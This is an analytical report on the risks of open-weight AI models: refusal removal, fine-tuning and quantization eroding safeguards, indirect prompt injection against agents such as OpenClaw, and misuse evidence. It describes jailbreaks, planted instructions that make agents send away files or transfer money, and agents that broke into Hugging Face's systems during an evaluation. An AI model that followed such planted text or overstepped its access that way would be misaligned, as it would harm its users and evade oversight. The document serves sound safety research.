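The test gives strong evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but weaker evidence about the harm that follows. The article doesn't establish that the answers about weapons were accurate or went beyond what someone could find in a library. Accuracy doesn't matter for the abusive stories, because producing the text is itself the harm. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person, but is now much easier for the average person. Many people don't need to do it themselves, because thousands of altered models already exist.

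Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models, and that it evaluates its own thoroughly before release. A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its models can do before it publishes them. If someone can remove a model's refusals in ten minutes, its developer has to consider before release what the model could do without them. Some developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to undo.

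### Hosted models fail too

Defenders of open weights can fairly object that hosted models are often jailbroken too. Far.ai's hundreds of universal jailbreaks were for hosted models, and Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If an attacker can get the same answer from either kind of model, the hosted model's extra safeguards seem to achieve little.

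However, a host can act once it learns of the failure, as Anthropic did during the suspension of its models in June 2026. The government's order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1.

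The new classifier that fixed the bypass also flags more harmless coding requests. The bypass wasn't a very hard test, because according to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so it gave attackers nothing new. A jailbreak that unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities might take longer to fix. Attackers could use it in the meantime, and the host couldn't take back any answers they had already copied.

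A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A hosted service could notice the blocked requests and close the account before one succeeded, but someone running the model on a private computer needs only time and electricity to keep trying.

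Companies that host models use what they learn from misuse. Anthropic (2026), for example, says it disrupted malicious operations on its service between December 2025 and August 2026 and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what a banned user does next. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February. Someone Anthropic bans can therefore download a model about as good at cyber tasks as the one Anthropic offered a few months ago. The ban mainly denies them what the newest hosted models can do that GLM-5.2 can't.

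## How do models fail on inputs and changes nobody foresaw?

A model can fail without a malicious user, either because tests missed a fault or because a deployer changed the model for an innocent reason. A developer that publishes the weights can't count on fixing such faults later, so it has to find them before release, but testing is a poor way to find rare failures.

### What a clean test rules out

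Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times for some failure, such as recommending a fatal drug dose, and never sees it. If the model fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)^10,000

If a model fails in 3 of every 10,000 uses on average, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. At higher failure rates a clean result would be even less likely, so a developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. With a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests aren't enough to show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

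The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and they rarely are. Test questions tend to be short and tidy, while users paste in scanned forms, switch languages halfway through and carry on conversations for hours. Deployers add standing instructions that the developer has never seen. If 10,000 test questions are rewordings of the same 50, they are not 10,000 independent tests. Tests also only measure failures that somebody thought to look for, so more questions of the same kind would not have revealed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy.

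A host can make its tests more realistic by drawing them from past traffic or from a small trial with real users, though neither helps much if people later use the model differently. The developer of a downloadable model has no such traffic unless it also runs the model as a service, and even then its customers may not resemble the people who download the model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to show up

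Even realistic tests are small. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The paper's method uses a small sample to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

An ordinary test records whether the model's answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a question 99 times and answers it once, the elicitation probability is about 1%. A test that included the question only once would probably record a refusal.

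The forecast depends only on the most dangerous queries in the sample. A larger sample will usually contain a worse one, and the method estimates how much worse. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Roughly, if *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst query, then −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

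In the invented example below, the developer has measured the first two rows. −ln *p* falls by a third from the first row to the second, so the forecast reduces it by a third at each later step.

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Chance that it elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

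The researchers plot the ten highest values of −ln(−ln *p*) in the sample against the logarithm of how rare each value is, fit a straight line to the points, and extend the line.

A failure can also become likely over many queries, as it can over repeated jailbreak attempts, even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one such answer would be more than 99% likely.

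The researchers tried the method on Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%, which is worse for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

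Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't quite what a developer wants to know. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

In another experiment, which involved no malicious user, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those deployers write, making Claude an assistant with various personalities for sales, medicine and other fields. They forecast how likely the worst of these was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of only 5 percentage points. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match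 what it does when it is free to act.

The forecasting method has only been tested up to about a thousand times the sample size, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating a million-fold. The forecast also depends on only the ten worst test queries, so a different sample can change it noticeably. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes real queries come from the same source as the test queries. The ten worst queries in English are of little use for predicting how the model will behave in Amharic, or against an attacker who adapts to its answers. Jones and colleagues suggest continuously updating the forecast from live traffic, which would ease several of these problems but requires access to that traffic.

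### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. Besides deliberate attacks, they tried ordinary public training sets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers.

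They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure to 19.7%, and using 1,000 examples didn't reduce it further.

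These models are very old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless data from up to five fields and averaged their refusal rates over seven safety tests. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 cases. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
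|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code barely affected Qwen3 but reduced the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, so a deployer can't predict the damage from the type of data alone. Each figure comes from a single training run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, found that even the random seed can change the measured safety. The small differences in the table may therefore be noise, but drops of 30 or 40 points are much less likely to be, especially when nearly all the results are in the same direction.

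A simple explanation is that these training sets contain thousands of answered requests and hardly any refusals, so the training rewards compliance. Some researchers also think refusal depends on a small part of the weights, which further training easily overwrites. Seth and colleagues note that others dispute this, having found that a model's safety and abilities are not so easy to separate.

Whether medical fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 called UltraMedical scored 61.2 on a measure of unsafe responses, against 1.6 for the original. Another medical version of the same model scored 4.8. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other medical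 families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, became less safe. A hospital that read only one of these papers could draw the wrong conclusion about UltraMedical. It would do better to test the version it plans to use, on the requests it expects.

General safety tests may miss the harm that matters most to a deployer. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help with credit assessments. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a bank might accept. But fine-tuning made an existing fault worse on prompts that tried to get the model to break fair-lending rules. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of its answers that gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairs brought the refusal rate back to 8.3%, but 83.3% of answers still gave biased reasons.

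Repairs worked much better on general refusals. One method, which trains the finished model against harmful answers, raised the smaller Llama's refusal rate after code training from 13.6% to 99.1%. Another adds a correction to the weights and takes seconds. Repairs can also do damage, and one left a model unable to solve a standard set of maths problems. A deployer has to know that something is wrong, choose a repair and test the model again. This is harder for someone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned, because the stranger may not have said what data they used.

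### Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer

People who run models themselves often compress them first, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on an ordinary laptop instead of a specialised machine. The weights become less precise, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values.

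Moderately rounding a model's weights leaves most of its abilities intact, which can hide the damage to its safeguards. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that after rounding to 3 bits, models gave biased answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items they had answered without bias before. Standard quality measures did not reveal the change. Developers usually train safe behaviour at full precision, without allowing for how later compression might affect it.

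A deployer can cause similar damage without changing the weights. A running model keeps a short-term memory of the conversation, called the KV cache, which many deployers compress to save space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts. Safe behaviour broke down suddenly, at 6 bits in a Qwen model but only at 2 bits in a Gemma model, so no single setting was safe for all of them. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't reveal the breakdown. Two hospitals could download identical weights and get different refusals because they compress the cache differently.

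Programs that compress long documents before the model reads them can also lower refusal rates, according to *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), although adding a corrective signal to the compressed text restored the refusals. However, *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals, and moderate 4-bit compression preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. It makes sense to run safety tests on the compressed model with the settings it will have in use.

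### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Many people now run agents, programs in which a model reads email, browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for it. For example, a user asks for a summary of recent messages in a group chat, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The model receives the request and the messages as one stream of text and may follow the instruction as well as the request. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the attacker never has to interact with the agent directly.

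OpenClaw is a popular agent that people install on their own machines. It usually has the same privileges as its owner, and by default its main session isn't isolated from the rest of the computer, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). A hidden instruction could in theory make it rewrite its own settings and switch off its security features.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it working email and chat accounts, files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They planted 169 attacks where the agent would come across them. Some put the harmful instruction at the end of an ordinary checklist, and others forged a record of approvals. The goals included sending away private files, disabling the firewall and transferring money. An attack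 counted as a success only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

Attack success rates ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with every model, because OpenClaw passed group messages to the model under the same label as its owner's requests. Of the other 154 attacks, 3 succeeded with Claude and 35 with Gemini. Much of the risk with Claude therefore came from the agent software, and OpenClaw's maintainers could reduce it without changing the model.

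Open-weight models were not always worse. Kimi K2.5 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex (16.6% against 27.2%). GLM-5 was about level with GPT-5.3-Codex overall, but it followed half of the instructions hidden in local documents, while Claude followed none. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a larger public competition, open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than Claude, Grok and GPT models to attacks that had worked elsewhere.

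Later tests suggest that the problem persists. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tried 30 hidden instructions on two coding agents and found that 23.3% worked on OpenAI's Codex and 16.7% on Anthropic's Claude Code. Attacks through OpenClaw's memory file, which carries notes between sessions, led to the attacker's intended actions more often, in 43.3% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 93.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model.

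A deployer can reduce the risk by checking what the agent tries to do, as well as what it reads. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for suspicious text and a program that allows each action, blocks it or asks the owner first. With these defenses in place, none of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, and the program interrupted only 9 of 899 actions during harmless work. The researchers had written the rules with these attacks in mind, so new attacks would probably succeed more often. Someone also has to install the protection. If OpenClaw runs on a hosted model, the host can at least filter the text that reaches the model. With a downloaded model, only the owner can notice the attack, and the owner may not be watching while the agent works.

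### How a flaw spreads to derivatives

Most people who need a specialised model start from an existing one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees in which people had fine-tuned one model, then fine-tuned the result.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether fine-tuned models inherit their base models' weaknesses. They developed jailbreak prompts on several base models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts consistently worked better on those versions than prompts developed on unrelated models did. Other faults, such as poor medical advice in a particular language, probably carry over too unless the fine-tuning happens to correct them, though this experiment didn't test that.

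It is hard to say how common inherited flaws are. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. Of the 3,765 that named a parent model, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. That suggests most of these flaws arose in the derived models, or that the checks missed them in the parents. The count is also incomplete, because naming a parent is optional and nobody verifies it, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out. At least some flagged models were in public use, since 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face referred to one or more of them.

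When a developer corrects a base model, the models built from it don't change. Each maker has to download the new version, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Many of these derivatives are adapters, small sets of extra weights that work on top of a base model, and an adapter needs the exact version it was trained with, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). Using an old adapter with a corrected base model may therefore break the product. A small company has little reason to update a working product to fix a flaw its customers haven't noticed.

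Software makers don't seem to replace models often. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They tended to add new models and keep the old ones. These figures don't show how many projects ignored a particular correction, since a project may keep a model that has nothing wrong with it. But a developer who publishes a correction should expect many copies of the old version to stay in use for a long time.

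A company that downloads its model avoids unwanted updates, but it has to find out about every useful correction itself. Customers of a hosted model can't go back to an old version once the host stops serving it.

Sometimes a correction doesn't even reach the download page. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes AraBERT, an Arabic language model whose developers published a fix on the code-sharing site GitHub on March 12, 2020. The weights on Hugging Face did not change until July 7, and until then people who downloaded the model there could not tell from the page that a fix existed. Even after the update, the page did not indicate whether the new file included the fix.

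## What misuse has been observed, and how much goes unseen?

Nobody keeps central records of what people do with downloaded models, so researchers have to estimate misuse from indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Police and hotline reports | Crimes and illegal material that somebody found | Whatever stays private, and usually which model made it |
| Victims' reports | Harm that a victim noticed and reported | Victims who don't know or don't come forward |
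| Internet scans | Computers running models that strangers can reach | Computers behind a firewall, and what people ask the models |
| Hosting-site data | Which altered models are available and popular | What happens after the download |
| Misuse of hosted models | What abusers ask when a host can see them | Abusers who choose a model nobody monitors |

### Sexual abuse imagery

Open-weight image models can run on home computers, and some people alter them to make sexual images of children. No company sees the requests, but some of the images end up online, where hotlines find them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, runs Europe's largest such hotline. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

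The growth rate depends heavily on what the IWF counts. Reports containing such imagery rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The increase in the title of the IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) presumably refers to videos alone, because images and videos together rose by only 14%. If so, videos rose from about 13 to 3,443, while still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video, but analysts may also have searched different sites or mistaken more of the artificial images for real ones.

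AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are getting harder to recognise. Analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is artificial, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). Better models make fewer mistakes, so analysts may count the most convincing images as photographs. The number of images also doesn't show how many victims there are, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) reports that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos.

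These figures cover AI imagery of any origin, so they don't show how much came from open-weight models. For example, the IWF found some on AI companion sites, whose operators could be running a downloaded model or using someone else's service.

Victims can report images that a hotline would never find, such as a fake that pupils pass around in a private chat. Children in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The service received 1,894 submissions in 2025, according to the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, so suspected fakes made up about a fifth of that year's total. Some of the suspected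 fakes may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software. The increase could partly reflect greater awareness, because a child has to know about both the image and the service to make a report.

### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how extremists use technology, keeps a list of plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, though this doesn't show that AI made the attacks possible. Most cases become known through arrests and trials, months or years later, and an attacker who deleted a downloaded model might never appear on the list.

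The organisation has also tested whether models will answer requests for help with terrorism. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each model got one attempt at each request, with no jailbreak or follow-up questions. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. In 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it.

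The stated purpose made a large difference. The models complied 17% of the time when the testers said they wanted to cause harm, but 42% of the time when the testers made the same requests and presented themselves as researchers. CAISI saw a similar effect when it tested GLM-5.2.

Open-weight models weren't consistently less safe than hosted ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, had the safest results, and China's MiniMax was close behind. But two open-weight models that someone had modified to remove their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

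The pilot measured what models would do for a terrorist, not what terrorists actually ask them to do. Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. Tech Against Terrorism replies that an altered model on a private computer is now cheap and simple too, and very hard to detect. This makes future misuse more plausible, but the difficulty of detection also means the organisation's own list will probably miss much of it.

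### Exposed servers and altered models

Internet scans can find some of the computers that run open-weight models. Many people run these models with a program called Ollama. By default, only someone on the same computer can use it, but owners can open it to the whole internet, sometimes by mistake. Over 293 days, two security research groups, SentinelLABS and Censys, found 175,108 open installations in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*.

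Far fewer of these computers were available at any one time. The scans detected 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half of the computers had models set up to do more than write text, such as run code or operate other software. A stranger could use an exposed computer to write spam at the owner's expense, and an investigator who traced the traffic might suspect the owner. The scans showed how many computers were open to such abuse, but not how often it happened.

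At least 201 of the computers, about 0.1% of the total, gave their model standard instructions to ignore its safeguards. This is a poor estimate of how many people misuse open models. The researchers could see only the instructions that a computer revealed, and someone whose model no longer refuses anything doesn't need such instructions. A careful criminal also has no reason to leave a computer open to strangers, so the scans mostly find careless owners.

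The Financial Times found thousands of altered models available to download from hosting sites, where download counts show roughly which ones are popular. But a researcher who studies refusals and a fraudster who wants to avoid them can download the same file, and the site has no record of what either does next. The counts also exclude any copies shared through other sites or private chats.

### Cyberattacks with open models and resold access

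On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using security-testing programs in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of these programs, used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

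Whether an attacker uses an open model or resold access matters a lot, because a host can still detect and block attacks that use resold access. Without separate figures for each, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to open models.

According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. The programs gave the typical attacker no new capability, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Basic security measures would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The programs produce so much suspicious activity that they are easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. Because noisy attacks are easier to detect, the agency's picture is probably biased towards clumsy ones. Someone who used the same open model only to write a convincing email, and did the rest by hand, might leave no sign that AI was involved.

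Hosts see misuse on their own services in much more detail, and some researchers use this evidence to predict what happens elsewhere. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe starts from malware work that Google and the security company CrowdStrike have documented. Saxe expects open models to let attackers do such work in private, find unknown flaws in software, and run long romance and investment scams with little human effort.

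People probably want the same kinds of help from hosted and open models. But hosts' records are a poor basis for estimating how much misuse happens on private computers, because abusers choose which type to use, and those who fear getting caught have a reason to avoid hosted models. Abusers who need the strongest model have a reason to use a hosted one, since Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

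### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. It had held them back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The release tested a prediction that people had been arguing about since April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos.

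By September, anyone could download a similar model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they aren't neutral.

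In early October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the fears had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert wrote that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Security incidents would have increased, but this would have looked like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden jump in risk.

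A quiet month is good evidence against the worst predictions. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down a country's power grid, everyone would have noticed, even without knowing which model was responsible. It is much weaker evidence about smaller attacks. Suppose attackers used the model in 100 break-ins, and each had a 1% chance of becoming public with the model's name attached. The chance that no such case would come to light is

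0.99^100 ≈ 37%

These numbers are invented, but investigators often cannot find out which model an attacker ran on a private computer. Victims may also take weeks to discover a break-in, and longer to disclose it.

Later in October, a wave of serious flaws in widely used software became public, including one in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. People began to call it "Black October". Lambert was already facing steady criticism. Some critics objected that Lambert was refuting a claim nobody had made, because AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster.

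Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, quoted Wiblin and Anthropic, which had warned in April that the fallout "could be severe". Lambert mostly stood by the original argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming, because the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. Lambert still doubted that public infrastructure would fail, and so far the trouble had mainly affected companies that run large digital products.

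Black October doesn't show that open models had made attackers more dangerous, either. A disclosed flaw is one that somebody has reported, and often fixed. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview, a hosted model, found more than 10,000 such flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. Disclosures were also rising well before October. By mid-year they were 46% above a February forecast, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. AI-assisted discovery was one cause, but people were also reporting far more flaws through GitHub, and one organisation was assigning official numbers to a backlog of older flaws.

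*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November, UK officials had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in discovered ones. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because the attacks the NCSC described relied on familiar weaknesses. The three-week gap may also reflect how long an agency takes to recognise a trend.

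GLM-5.3 came out just before attacks began to rise, so it may have contributed. But attack programs were also spreading, hosted models were improving, and resellers were offering illegal access to those models. To separate these possible causes, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used in a reasonably large sample of cases. They might learn this from seized computers or a reseller's records, but both are hard to get.

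### Epoch AI's test

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing records by testing what an attacker could do. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) did this with GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They studied a weakness in how software companies release updates. Mozilla sometimes publishes a fix to the code of its Firefox browser before users receive the update, and in the meantime an attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix.

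GLM-5.3 built web pages that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited them in Firefox, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using only information available when each version came out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Such an attack used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading hosted model.

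The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the spending on the Firefox research. The total was more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so a first attack would probably cost much more than later ones. The team spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome and failed to compromise it. Lambert also points out that after finding a way in, a criminal still has to get people to visit the page.

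Ament and colleagues described the task to the model as a security exercise, but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. They met no refusals, and none of the hosting services they used to run GLM-5.3, including Z.ai's own, stopped them. This supports Anthropic's low opinion of the model's safeguards.

The test also helped Firefox's users, because GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed in the version released on October 27. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. They advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and to release updates faster.

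### What defenders gain from open models

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have access to models like GLM-5.3, and that a few companies should not control who gets them. Anthropic's researchers partly agree, saying that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people secure their systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Hugging Face reportedly used GLM-5.2 in its response. *When guardrails go wrong*, an opinion piece, cites this as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. After a break-in, a security team has to examine attack code, and a hosted model's filters may block requests for help with this because they look like an attack. The team may also prefer not to send evidence to an outside company, especially if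 that company's own agents carried out the break-in.

One incident can't show how much difference the model made. A hosted model that relaxes its filters for verified security teams might have worked as well, if the team had already been verified. But hosted models can become unavailable at a bad time. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic's most advanced models became unavailable in June, when the government's restrictions proved too complicated to follow. Defenders who relied on them had to find something else.

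AI may not benefit attackers and defenders equally. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes harm them more. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can move on to another target, but a hospital can't let its agent experiment on the computers that hold patient records. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence systems aren't yet reliable enough.

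The benefits also depend on having people who can use the model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that spend little on security because they assume attackers won't bother with them. AI weakens that assumption by making it cheaper to attack many small targets, and the paper predicts that improvements in AI-assisted defence will offset only a little of the added risk. A large software company can use a model to find flaws in its code and assign engineers to fix them. A small firm with no security staff mostly depends on its suppliers to find the flaws, and then has to install the updates before someone attacks.

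## How can the risk of a release be estimated beforehand?

Evidence of misuse arrives slowly and is incomplete, and by the time it arrives the developer can't take the model back. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to estimate the harm in advance, including harm from versions that other people will make.

### Testing the worst version

Developers usually test a model by sending it harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and recording how often it helps. This can reveal dangers, but it gives only a lower bound on the harm the model can do, because a prompt they didn't try might have worked. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can't try every prompt, since there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

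The real figure for an open-weight model can far exceed that bound, because an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt. Che and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and tried eight methods of removing that knowledge. The most successful method reduced the score to 26%, about the same as guessing. Five kinds of prompt attack raised it to 28% at most, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Modifying the model itself raised the score to 66%.

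Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect, and Che and colleagues recommend a similar safety margin for models. A developer can train a copy of its model to misbehave, then measure what the copy can do.

Removing safeguards matters more for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without their safeguards. Each model's score was the share of dangerous biology requests it answered, multiplied by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores with and without safeguards.

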